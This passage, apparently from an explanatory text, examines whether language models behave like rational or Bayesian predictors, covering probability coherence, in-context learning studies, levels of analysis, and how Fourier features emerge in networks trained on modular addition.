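where β now measures the strength of the pull. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, which are coherent, become the three answers above. Each term contributes an extra β/(*N* + 2β) = 0.1. One added term cancels the subtracted one, which leaves 0.1.

A deviation from an ideal can suggest an algorithm in this way, but it doesn't single one out. The models' answers fitted both the Bayesian Sampler and a rival theory, in which people count correctly but noise corrupts some of the cases. Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian Sampler partly because other researchers had argued that next-token prediction involves implicit Bayesian inference. Incoherent answers also don't show that a model is bad at its training objective, since a perfect predictor of people's text would reproduce any incoherent estimates they write.

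Zhu and Griffiths thought that such errors were inherent in next-token predictors, but newer models vary widely. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on a different law of probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the source's claim being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The overall probability that the claim is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the calculated one.

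The average gap between direct and calculated answers was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%. These persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculated ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. Both models learned from next-token prediction, so that objective alone can't explain why their errors went in opposite directions. The cause must lie in something that differs between them, such as their data, size or post-training.

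### Counting the cost of computation

An imperfect answer may still be the best one available for the effort. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the best strategy is the one with the greatest benefit after a deduction for the computation it requires.

Suppose a system estimates a probability of 0.5 by averaging *N* random samples, and each sample costs *c*. The expected squared error is 0.25/*N*, so the total cost is

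0.25/*N* + *cN*

which is lowest when *N* = √(0.25/*c*). If *c* is 0.01, the system should take five samples. If computation becomes four times cheaper, it should take ten. In the Bayesian Sampler with β = 1, going from five samples to ten would reduce the incoherence per extra term from 0.14 to 0.08. The analysis therefore predicts both that there will be errors and that they will shrink as computation gets cheaper.

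The evidence from language models is mixed. o1 used more tokens on improbable answers, as we would expect from a system that puts in more effort where it helps. But Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent. Potash tested each model at only one effort setting, so the study does not show how longer reasoning would affect the same model's coherence.

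It is also unclear which uses of resources an analysis should penalise. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is, and developers may or may not penalise long reasoning. If the training objective includes no such penalty, researchers add one by assumption, and they can usually find one that makes the observed behaviour look optimal.

### What the objective leaves open

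McCoy and colleagues conclude from their work on o1 that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a model went through. This makes predictions harder, because the objectives can favour different behaviour. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces some biases to the training text, others to the architecture, and others to the human raters whose preferences guide post-training.

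Post-training can also change how a model responds to frequency, rather than just weaken the response. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often models reuse the grammatical constructions of the person they are talking to. In seven of eight pre-trained models, overlap relative to people's was significantly lower for common constructions than for rare ones. Four of eight models trained to follow instructions showed the opposite pattern.

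A single objective is compatible with many functions. The Pythia models were trained on blocks of text, and the context for each prediction began at the start of the block. The objective therefore did not require them to treat a phrase from the middle of a block like one from the start. Yet Izzo found that their predictions matched the counts about equally well for phrases from either place. This generalisation came from the architecture and the learning process.

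Copies of a Pythia model trained from different random weights, with the data in a different order, made different predictions. Among the larger models, the copies' predictions were closer to one another than to the ideal, so they shared a systematic departure from it. This departure probably wasn't mainly due to one suspected cause, that a transformer's final layer is too narrow to express all the ideal probabilities. When Izzo fitted a simple table with the same restriction to about 84,000 contexts, it came much closer to the ideal than any of the models did. Whether a model also acquires goals that differ from its training objective is a separate question that matters for safety.

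The last difficulty is that researchers can choose the problem after seeing the behaviour. If GPT-4 had been better at counting to 29 than to 30, someone could have proposed that its real problem was to produce informative text, and that rare numbers are more informative. Critics of rational analysis call such explanations "just-so stories", and Anderson's sixth step, revising the assumptions until they work, makes these stories easy to produce.

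Independent evidence about the problem can help us choose between explanations of a behaviour. For instance, people take longer to recognise a sentence about a lawyer if they have learned many other facts about the lawyer. One explanation is that activation in memory has to spread over more connections. Anderson's explanation is that each fact is less likely to be the one they need. An experiment that varied the number of facts and their probabilities separately found that recognition time depended on the probabilities rather than the number.

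McCoy and colleagues likewise made their predictions from the objective, and they measured how common words and tasks were in web text, not in GPT-4's answers. The predictions could therefore be wrong, and sometimes were. They expected models to count common characters more accurately than rare ones, but GPT-4 counted emojis slightly more accurately than letters. They said they did not know why.

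## Do language models perform approximate Bayesian inference?

Bayes' rule explains the direction of GPT-4's errors when it decodes a cipher. It also specifies the best way to learn from examples, and some researchers think language models approximate it when they learn from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

Saying that a language model performs approximate Bayesian inference could mean that its outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor, which is a claim at Marr's computational level. It could also mean that the network represents how probable each hypothesis is, or that it produces its outputs by updating that representation as evidence arrives. These last two claims are algorithmic, and neither follows from a match between outputs.

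### Two urns

Suppose the balls in urn A are 80% red and 20% blue, and those in urn B are 20% red and 80% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws three balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. They come out red, red, blue. How likely is the next one to be red?

Before the draws, each urn has a probability of 0.5, which is its *prior*. Urn A produces red, red, blue with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and urn B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The *posterior*, or the probability of each urn given the draws, is proportional to the prior times these numbers. It comes to 0.8 for urn A and 0.2 for urn B. The *posterior predictive* averages the two urns' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

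0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A perfect next-token predictor would give the same answer. Out of 100,000 training sequences from these urns, about 8,000 would begin with red, red, blue, and about 5,440 of those, or 68%, would continue with red. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states that, in general, when training sequences come from a mixture of tasks, the predictor with the lowest average error is the posterior predictive. But a large table of counts would also give 68% without representing the urns.

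Xie and others proposed in 2021 that language models infer a hidden concept shared by the examples in a prompt. Their formula has the same form as the urn calculation:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | concept, prompt) × *P*(concept | prompt)

summed over concepts. For instance, "Greece: Athens" could come from a list of capitals or a list of largest cities. "China: Beijing" fits only the capitals, since Shanghai is larger, so a model that continues "Turkey:" should now favour Ankara over Istanbul. On this account, the model learned the possible concepts during training, and the examples only help it pick one. Xie and others supported the proposal with a mathematical analysis and with transformers trained on artificial text from a mixture of sources.

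### Particular tasks or tasks in general

A predictor that allows for only two urns does badly when the balls come from a third. If 19 of 20 balls are red, the posterior for urn A is almost 1, but the predicted probability of red can't rise above 0.8. If we instead treat every mixture of red and blue as equally likely beforehand, applying Bayes' rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the count. The prediction is then (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.91. After red, red, blue it would be (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

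Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked when transformers behave like each kind of predictor. They generated between 4 and 4,096 tasks of the same kind and trained small transformers on sequences from them. The *memorising predictor* has a prior that covers only those training tasks:

*M*(next | seen) = Σ *P*(task | seen) × *P*(next | task)

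The *generalising predictor*, *G*, replaces the sum over training tasks with an integral over every task the researchers could have generated. They used three kinds of task:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with 8 to 16 types of ball. The memorising predictor compares the draws with every urn from training. The generalising predictor gives type *k* a probability of (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*C* + *m*), where *n*ₖ of the *C* balls so far were of that type and there are *m* types.
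- **Linear regression.** Each task is a set of coefficients *w*, and the sequence contains inputs *x* with outputs *y* = *w* · *x* + noise. The memorising predictor averages the coefficients from training, each weighted by exp(−*S*/2σ²), where *S* is its sum of squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression, which fits the examples but pulls the coefficients towards zero.
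- **Classification.** A sequence lists items with labels of 0 or 1, then ends with a distorted copy of one of them. The memorising predictor compares the copy with every item from training, and the generalising predictor compares it with the items in the sequence.

These predictors can give very different estimates. Suppose a regression task has one coefficient, σ² is 1, and the training tasks had coefficients of 1 and 3. After the single example *x* = 1, *y* = 2.5, the memorising predictor assigns probability 0.73 to the coefficient 3, so its estimate is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46. Ridge regression instead estimates *xy*/(*x*² + σ²) = 2.5/2 = 1.25.

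Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Those trained on an intermediate number resembled the generalising predictor at first and the memorising one after more training. Earlier researchers had called this shift "transient generalisation". The order is puzzling because the memorising predictor almost always has a lower error on the training tasks, so the training objective alone doesn't explain why a network would generalise first.

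### When generalisation fades

To explain the change, Wurgaft's group used rational analysis, as Anderson had for human memory. They described a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)), where

η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β) ln 2

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. *K*_M and *K*_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by writing each predictor as a short program, compressing it together with any data it needed, and counting the bits. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

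The first term is the evidence for memorising, which builds up more slowly as training goes on because the network's error falls by smaller amounts. The second is a penalty for complexity, which reflects a bias toward simple solutions that researchers have often observed in neural networks. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the evidence, so the generalising predictor gets most of the weight.

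For illustration, suppose α = 0.5, γΔ*L* = 0.08 and the penalty is 10. After 10,000 steps, η is 0.08 × 100 − 10 = −2, and the memorising predictor has a weight of 12%. After 22,500 steps, η is 0.08 × 150 − 10 = 2, and its weight is 88%.

The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Without examining the weights, the researchers fitted these numbers to the transformers' predictions on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. They did this for 72 combinations of network size, sequence length and task size. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the predictions for regression (*R*² = 0.97) and agreed with the transformer 92% of the time for classification. For urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The fit does not cover the start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.

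Setting η to zero gives the training time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

*N*\* = [(*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β) ln 2 / (γΔ*L*)]^(1/(1−α))

Since 1/(1 − α) is greater than 1, this time should grow faster than the ratio in brackets. In the invented example, the switch happens after 15,625 steps. If adding tasks doubled the complexity penalty, the switch would happen after 62,500 steps, and if it also halved Δ*L*, after 250,000. If there were so many tasks that the two predictors gave nearly the same answers, Δ*L* would approach zero and generalisation might never fade.

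Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the urns, training for up to 10 million steps. The time to switch did grow faster than the number of tasks, though the last two transitions came later than the formula predicted. They suspect that gradually reducing the size of the training steps, which had kept the earlier runs close to the formula, lost its effect over such long runs.

This is strong evidence about outputs, and the account is general because it doesn't specify a mechanism. Earlier studies attributed generalisation in classification to induction heads, and its loss to their declining role. But Wurgaft and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on an urn task, and generalisation fades in these networks even though they never develop induction heads. The same trade-off between error and complexity accounts for the loss with and without induction heads. The formula doesn't establish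 that a network contains two predictors and a weight for each, and the researchers say they don't explain how a transformer would combine them.

### Tasks with known answers

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues built artificial tasks that they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*. The exact posterior for these tasks is known, and they have too many possible versions for a network to memorise.

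In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output symbol. The network receives the pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible rules, and each training sequence used a new one. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 25%.

The researchers compared the network's uncertainty with the correct amount, using entropy:

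*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy of four equally likely outputs is 2 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct entropy by an average of 0.003 bits, while a network of similar size without attention or any other way to compare positions was off by 1.85 bits. Two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different answers, so the distributions were also compared directly. Making the transformer's distribution identical to the correct one would require moving 2.7% of the probability.

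The other main task used *hidden Markov models*, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces the symbols we see. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, and a neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If the prior probability of rain today is 0.5 and the neighbour has an umbrella, the posterior probability of rain is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. The probability of rain tomorrow, before we see the neighbour again, is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69. The exact solution repeats this update and prediction for every new symbol.

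Each sequence had its own rules for five states and five symbols, and the transformer read these rules at the start. On sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, the transformer's entropy was off by 0.000075 bits. The error was 0.029 bits at 50 observations, and it did not jump suddenly beyond 20. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned one rule for all positions instead of a separate calculation for each.

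Both results concern what the network computes, as the researchers say themselves. For the pairing task, a network can give the right probabilities by excluding the outputs it has already seen and dividing the probability equally among the rest, without representing a posterior over 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rules. For the hidden Markov models, the network can't be updating a belief one observation at a time. Each update needs the result of the previous one, and a transformer can pass a result from an earlier position to a later one only by moving up a layer. This transformer had nine layers and handled 50 observations, so it must combine several observations in one layer or take some other shortcut.

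Mamba approximates the same Bayesian ideal as the transformer by different means. It has no attention and instead updates a running state at each position. On hidden Markov models, its error was lower, at 0.024 bits compared with 0.049 for the transformer.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

In the pairing task, the network only has to find the right rule within a known set. Scientists often face the harder problem of working out which kind of rule applies. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) built tasks of this type in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. In one, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 15. Half of the sequences follow a shift, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around to 0 after 15. The other half follow an arbitrary pairing.

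If the first pair is 3 → 8, a shift would have to add 5, but an arbitrary pairing fits just as well. A shift by 5 must then map 10 to 15, whereas an arbitrary pairing has one chance in 15 of doing so. If the next pair is 10 → 15, the odds in favour of a shift become 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability to 99.5%. The probability of the simpler kind of rule rises quickly because it allows fewer outcomes.

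The researchers trained one set of transformers on ordinary numbers and another on symbols whose meanings changed with every sequence. When a rule involved arithmetic, each sequence started with a key to the new meanings. Apart from shifts, they tried rules that multiply by a constant, rules that swap symbols in pairs (if 3 → 9, then 9 → 3), and rules of the form *ax* + *b*:

| Kind of rule | Error with ordinary numbers (bits) | Error with changing symbols (bits) |
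|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Shifts | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| *ax* + *b* | 1.11 | Also failed |

Renaming the symbols doesn't change the exact Bayesian answer when the key is given, but it ruined the transformers' performance on arithmetic. A transformer with 316 million parameters did hardly better on renamed shifts than one with 2.8 million. When the symbols kept the same unusual meanings throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. Transformers could also learn to read the key perfectly, but when they had to read it and then add, they got only 18.6% of answers right. The networks evidently learned to compute particular posterior predictives, and only when the necessary arithmetic was simple enough for gradient descent to find, instead of learning a general procedure for Bayesian inference that works for any hypothesis they can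 express.

All these networks were tested on the task they had been trained on. Dalal and colleagues also gave a text version of the swapping task to five production models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models generally became more certain as evidence accumulated, but GPT-4o's entropy was off by 0.60 bits, about 55 times the error of the specially trained transformer. The researchers also calculated the probability of a swapping rule implied by each model's predictions. GPT-4o's was off by 0.18 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50, which is no better than ignoring the evidence. These measurements are rough because the researchers used only the five most probable tokens for some models and estimated the probabilities from 20 answers for others.

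### Learning from imagined data

When we draw balls from an urn and put them back, the order of the colours carries no information. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if every reordering of it is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, a predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable behaves exactly as if it had a prior over urns and updated it by Bayesian inference.

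Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence called the *martingale property*. For all *n* and *k*,

*P*(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) = *P*(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ)

In other words, the prediction for the next ball must equal the prediction for any later one. We can check this by letting a predictor imagine some draws. After red, red, blue, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 0.6. If it imagines a red ball next, the probability rises to 4/6, and if it imagines a blue one, it falls to 3/6. The average is

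0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

so the imagined ball has no effect on average. This is as it should be, because the predictor made the ball up. If the two probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.5, the average would have been 0.68, and the predictor would have changed its estimate without any new evidence.

Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether that patient comes first or last.

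Researchers gave about six models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, random sequences of zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with symptoms and diagnoses. The models continued the data many times, and the researchers checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. Given 50 zeros and ones, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Violations were common when they generated 100 more. All but one of the models tested on the bell-curve numbers failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions.

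A Bayesian predictor should also become more certain at a particular rate as data accumulate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, and nobody has rebutted it for the models they tested, but it doesn't establish how far from Bayesian the models are.

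### What the order of examples costs

A language model's predictions also change when the examples in its prompt are reordered. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traced this to *positional encoding*, the information about each token's position that is built into a transformer. They trained small transformers on random zeros and ones with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. Without positional encoding, reordering the data made no difference beyond rounding error. That result was inevitable because the network had no information about order, but it does identify positional encoding as the source of the effect in the other four cases.

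Restarting the position numbers at each example in a trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, reduced variation due to order by a factor of about 21 but made predictions slightly worse. On a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the average error from 0.12 to 0.66. A transformer needs positional information because order usually matters in language, so it can't ignore order whenever the data are exchangeable.

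Chlon and colleagues measure the effect of example order in log loss, the usual error measure in next-token prediction. Suppose the correct probability of red is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in the other. Its average extra loss is 0.031 bits per prediction. If it averaged its two answers, it would get 0.6 and have no extra loss. In general, the expected extra loss from using one order equals the extra loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative penalty for not averaging.

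After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. (The researchers gave a uniform distribution 1% weight in the predictions so that one bad prediction could not make the loss infinite.) Averaging predictions over 16 orderings of the examples reduced the loss by about 0.003 bits on multiple-choice exam questions. Averaging over orderings reduced it more, by about 0.15 bits per token, when the model answered questions from a set of documents.

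Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers are not exactly Bayesian, but argue that this raises the log loss used in training only slightly. The argument is sound for prediction, but log loss is not very sensitive to errors in moderate probabilities. In the example with red and blue balls, a swing of 20 percentage points added 0.031 bits to the loss, and such a swing would matter a good deal to a drug company deciding whether to stop a trial.

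The low loss after 256 examples is also weak evidence for a Bayesian account, because with so much data almost any sensible method gives the same answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that uses only the observed frequencies. After a single red ball, this predictor gives red a probability of 100%, while a Bayesian predictor still gives blue some probability. With four symbols and only four examples, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the frequency predictor. By 256 examples, the difference had shrunk to 0.001 bits.

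### Is there a posterior inside the network?

For random zeros and ones, the posterior depends only on the prior and on how many of each have appeared. Chlon and colleagues used a probe to read these counts almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. They then copied a small part of the activations, chosen to carry the relevant information, from a prompt with one set of counts into a prompt with another. This moved the output more than 85% of the way to what the first set would have produced. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

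This is good evidence that the model represents and uses the counts, but it doesn't show that the model represents a posterior over the possible urns. The predictor based on observed frequencies also uses counts. So does the generalising predictor, whose formula, (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*C* + *m*), gives the exact Bayesian answer in one division without listing the urns.

Agarwal and colleagues found that attention in their pairing network spread widely in the first layer and concentrated, by the last, on the symbols that were still possible. They interpret this as the network eliminating hypotheses from layer to layer. Removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, so every layer matters, but this doesn't show that each one performs a step of elimination. A stronger test would insert the activations for a different set of remaining hypotheses partway through the network, then check whether later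 layers update that set as Bayes' rule requires.

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, the same researchers (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looked for similar structure in larger models, including ones from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They report that a single direction in the last layer closely tracks each model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing this direction from Pythia-410M broke down the arrangement of activations by uncertainty, but the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not degrade proportionately. They concluded that the direction is a readout of uncertainty and that the rest of the calculation does not depend on it. In any case, a measure of uncertainty is not a posterior, because probabilities of 0.8 for urn A and 0.2 for urn B are exactly as uncertain as the reverse but lead to opposite predictions.

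There is fairly good evidence that language models' outputs are approximately Bayesian on simple tasks, and causal evidence that at least one model represents the quantities a Bayesian predictor would need. The evidence that language models compute their outputs by updating a posterior is much weaker.

### Can any predictor count as Bayesian?

Critics of Bayesian explanations object that researchers can always choose a prior that makes the behaviour they observed look right. The objection is correct if any hypotheses are allowed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and its next-token predictions follow from those probabilities. A Bayesian whose only hypothesis was that text comes from this model would make identical predictions. Without limits on the hypotheses, calling a model Bayesian is as uninformative as claiming that it implements an algorithm under an unrestricted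 alignment map.

The claim has content once researchers restrict the hypotheses, even if they leave the prior open. Suppose someone defends a model by saying that it has an unusual prior, equivalent to having already seen one red ball and eleven blue ones. After red, red, blue, it should then give red a probability of 3/15 = 0.2. If it imagines another ball, the average of its next predictions is

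0.2 × 4/16 + 0.8 × 3/16 = 0.2

The strange prior changes the prediction, but the martingale property still holds. When Falck and colleagues replaced an even prior with this one, the range of acceptable results in one of their tests changed by only about 0.0001. A different prior therefore can't explain the violations they found.

A defender could instead give up exchangeability and say that the model allows for the text changing subject, which is reasonable for a system trained on the internet. If the text had a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step, it would have a 63% chance of having left after 100 steps. Falck and colleagues anticipated this defence, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. But the defence also implies predictions that someone would have to test, such as how often the model should change the subject.

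Earlier researchers had called the generalising predictor "non-Bayesian" because it is not the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues made it Bayesian by using a prior that favours simple predictors. They based this prior on the compressed size of each predictor, and the resulting formula had to fit combinations of training time and number of tasks that they had not used to adjust it. Both constraints limited their freedom to save the theory by changing its assumptions. When they removed either the preference for simplicity or the slowing accumulation of evidence, the account no longer worked.

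In the wind tunnels, the researchers set the prior themselves when they generated the data, so an unknown prior can't explain a network's errors. Production models are harder to test because nobody knows what prior their training text should have given them. One solution is to estimate the prior from a few predictions and use it to predict the rest. Suppose a model gives red a probability of 0.5 before any draws and 0.6 after one red ball. If its prior is equivalent to having already drawn some number of imaginary balls, they must be two red and two blue, since (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. After red, red, blue, the model should then give red a probability of (2 + 2)/(4 + 3), or about 0.57. A model that gave 0.7 would not be updating that prior by Bayes' rule.

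## Is learning a further level of analysis?

Wurgaft and colleagues could predict when a network would stop generalising only because their formula included how long it had trained. Marr's three questions concern what a system does now, not how it came to do it. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr, called this a "surprising omission". He added two levels above the computational one: learning and development, and above that, evolution.

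Poggio argued, partly on practical grounds, that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it will end up using. If they knew how to evolve learning machines, they wouldn't even need to know the learning algorithm. He suggested that an explanation of how a system learns might be deeper and more useful than an explanation of the details it has learned. Deep networks have since become the best example of his point, though he dismissed them in the same paper as "likely to be just a distraction".

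In his main example, Poggio explains the layers of the visual cortex by their role in learning. An object can produce at least 10⁸ distinguishable images as it moves, turns and changes size, whereas we can probably distinguish no more than 1,000 types of dog. A system that first learns to ignore position, angle and size therefore has much less left to learn. Poggio estimated that this could reduce the number of examples needed to identify a face from about 10⁸ to one, and conjectured that the brain builds its layers during development for this reason.

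Before Poggio, Allen Newell and John Anderson had each added a level to Marr's list for the *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery, such as memory stores, on which a mind's algorithms run. Poggio's new levels concern where the algorithms come from.

### A short recipe for a long list of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand the code, but nobody can say how the trained network's millions of weights distinguish a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

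Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to how far each thing can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out many others that still matter. Recognising objects may be more like Go. We couldn't work out from any general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had trouble getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

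In 2019, Blake Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and others turned this idea into a general scheme for neuroscience. It explains a network by its objective function, its learning rule (how the weights change) and its architecture. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain also optimises objectives, and that these differ between regions and change as the brain develops.

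The obvious omission is the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of our account of vision. *Beyond the reducing valve* counts training data as a fourth element of the scheme. AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, has about 60 million weights. These take up roughly 240 megabytes, while its training images take up more than 100 gigabytes, so the recipe is hundreds of times longer than the weights if it includes the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data may be incompressible and propose dividing an explanation into compact principles and the data, but we can't explain why a network recognises balloons from the principles alone.

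The code, data and random numbers used in training would let us reproduce a network's weights, but they would explain little by themselves, because they wouldn't show which parts of the process matter. A full record of the network's calculation has the same limitation. To explain a network by its training, we have to connect a particular part of the training process with a particular property of the trained network.

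Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility of a compact language for describing trained networks. Researchers have since found circuits that let them describe some behaviours briefly, but not whole models.

### Why training on modular addition produces waves

When a network places numbers on circles to add them modulo *p*, its weights rise and fall in waves, which researchers call *Fourier features*. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived them from the training objective and the architecture. They made the following assumptions:

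- The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its total input instead of applying ReLU.
- There are at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, and *p* is a prime above 2.
- The training data contain all *p*² pairs of numbers.
- The objective includes a tiny penalty for large weights, based on the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors.
- Training finds the best possible solution to this objective.

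Each neuron has a weight *u*(*a*) for every possible first number, *v*(*b*) for every second number and *w*(*c*) for every answer. It adds

(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² *w*(*c*)

to the score of answer *c*. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight. A network that already gets every answer right can therefore keep reducing its error by increasing its weights, but the penalty makes this costly. The best solution is the one that separates right answers from wrong ones most widely for a given total size of weights.

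The *margin* measures this separation. For each pair of numbers, we subtract the highest wrong answer's score from the right answer's score. The margin is the smallest of these gaps, with the total size of the weights fixed at 1. An earlier theorem by Wei and others shows that the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty approaches zero. Morwani and colleagues then found the networks with the largest margin:

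1. Replace the smallest gap with the average gap between right and wrong answers. The average can't be lower than the margin, so its maximum is a ceiling on the margin. It is also a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so we can look for the best single neuron.
2. Expand the square into *u*(*a*)² + *v*(*b*)² + 2*u*(*a*)*v*(*b*). On average, the first two terms raise right and wrong answers equally, so only the product matters.
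3. Write *u*, *v* and *w* as sums of waves. Products of waves with different frequencies average out to zero. The neuron's contribution is then proportional to Σ *U*ₖ*V*ₖ*W*ₖ cos(αₖ + βₖ − γₖ), where *U*ₖ, *V*ₖ and *W*ₖ are the strengths of the waves with frequency *k*, and αₖ, βₖ and γₖ are their phases, or starting points.
4. Choose phases that make the cosine 1, make the three strengths equal, and put all the weight into one frequency. A frequency with a share *z* of the neuron's squared weights contributes an amount proportional to *z*^(3/2). One frequency with everything gives 1, two with half each give 2 × 0.5^(3/2) = 0.71, and ten with a tenth each give 0.32.
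5. Combine eight such neurons for each frequency to produce cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). Added over all the frequencies, this comes to (*p* − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. All the gaps are equal, so the smallest gap equals the average and the network reaches the ceiling.

The argument predicts the weights of every active neuron, apart from its frequency, phases and overall size λ:

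*u*(*a*) = λ cos(α + 2π*ka*/*p*)

*v*(*b*) = λ cos(β + 2π*kb*/*p*)

*w*(*c*) = λ cos(α + β + 2π*kc*/*p*)

It also predicts that at least one neuron uses each frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2.

Morwani and colleagues tested these predictions on a network with 500 neurons and *p* = 71. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all the strength of each neuron's input weights was in one frequency. In a similar network that the theorem doesn't cover, with ReLU and a more common penalty, the share was about 90%. Both networks used all the frequencies about equally often.

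The task alone does not explain the waves, because a network with no clear frequencies can also get every answer right. Morwani and colleagues describe one that assigns two neurons to each pair of numbers and works like a table of answers. For *p* = 71, its largest possible margin works out at about a sixth of the maximum, so the objective favours the waves. But the table would need 10,082 neurons, more than the network in the experiment had, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce the waves rather than the table.

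The theorem applies only partly to the transformers that researchers usually study. These also learn waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies they use grows roughly with the logarithm of *p*. The theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency, which means 29 of them for *p* = 59. Transformers differ in several ways from the network in the proof, and researchers usually train them on only some of the pairs.

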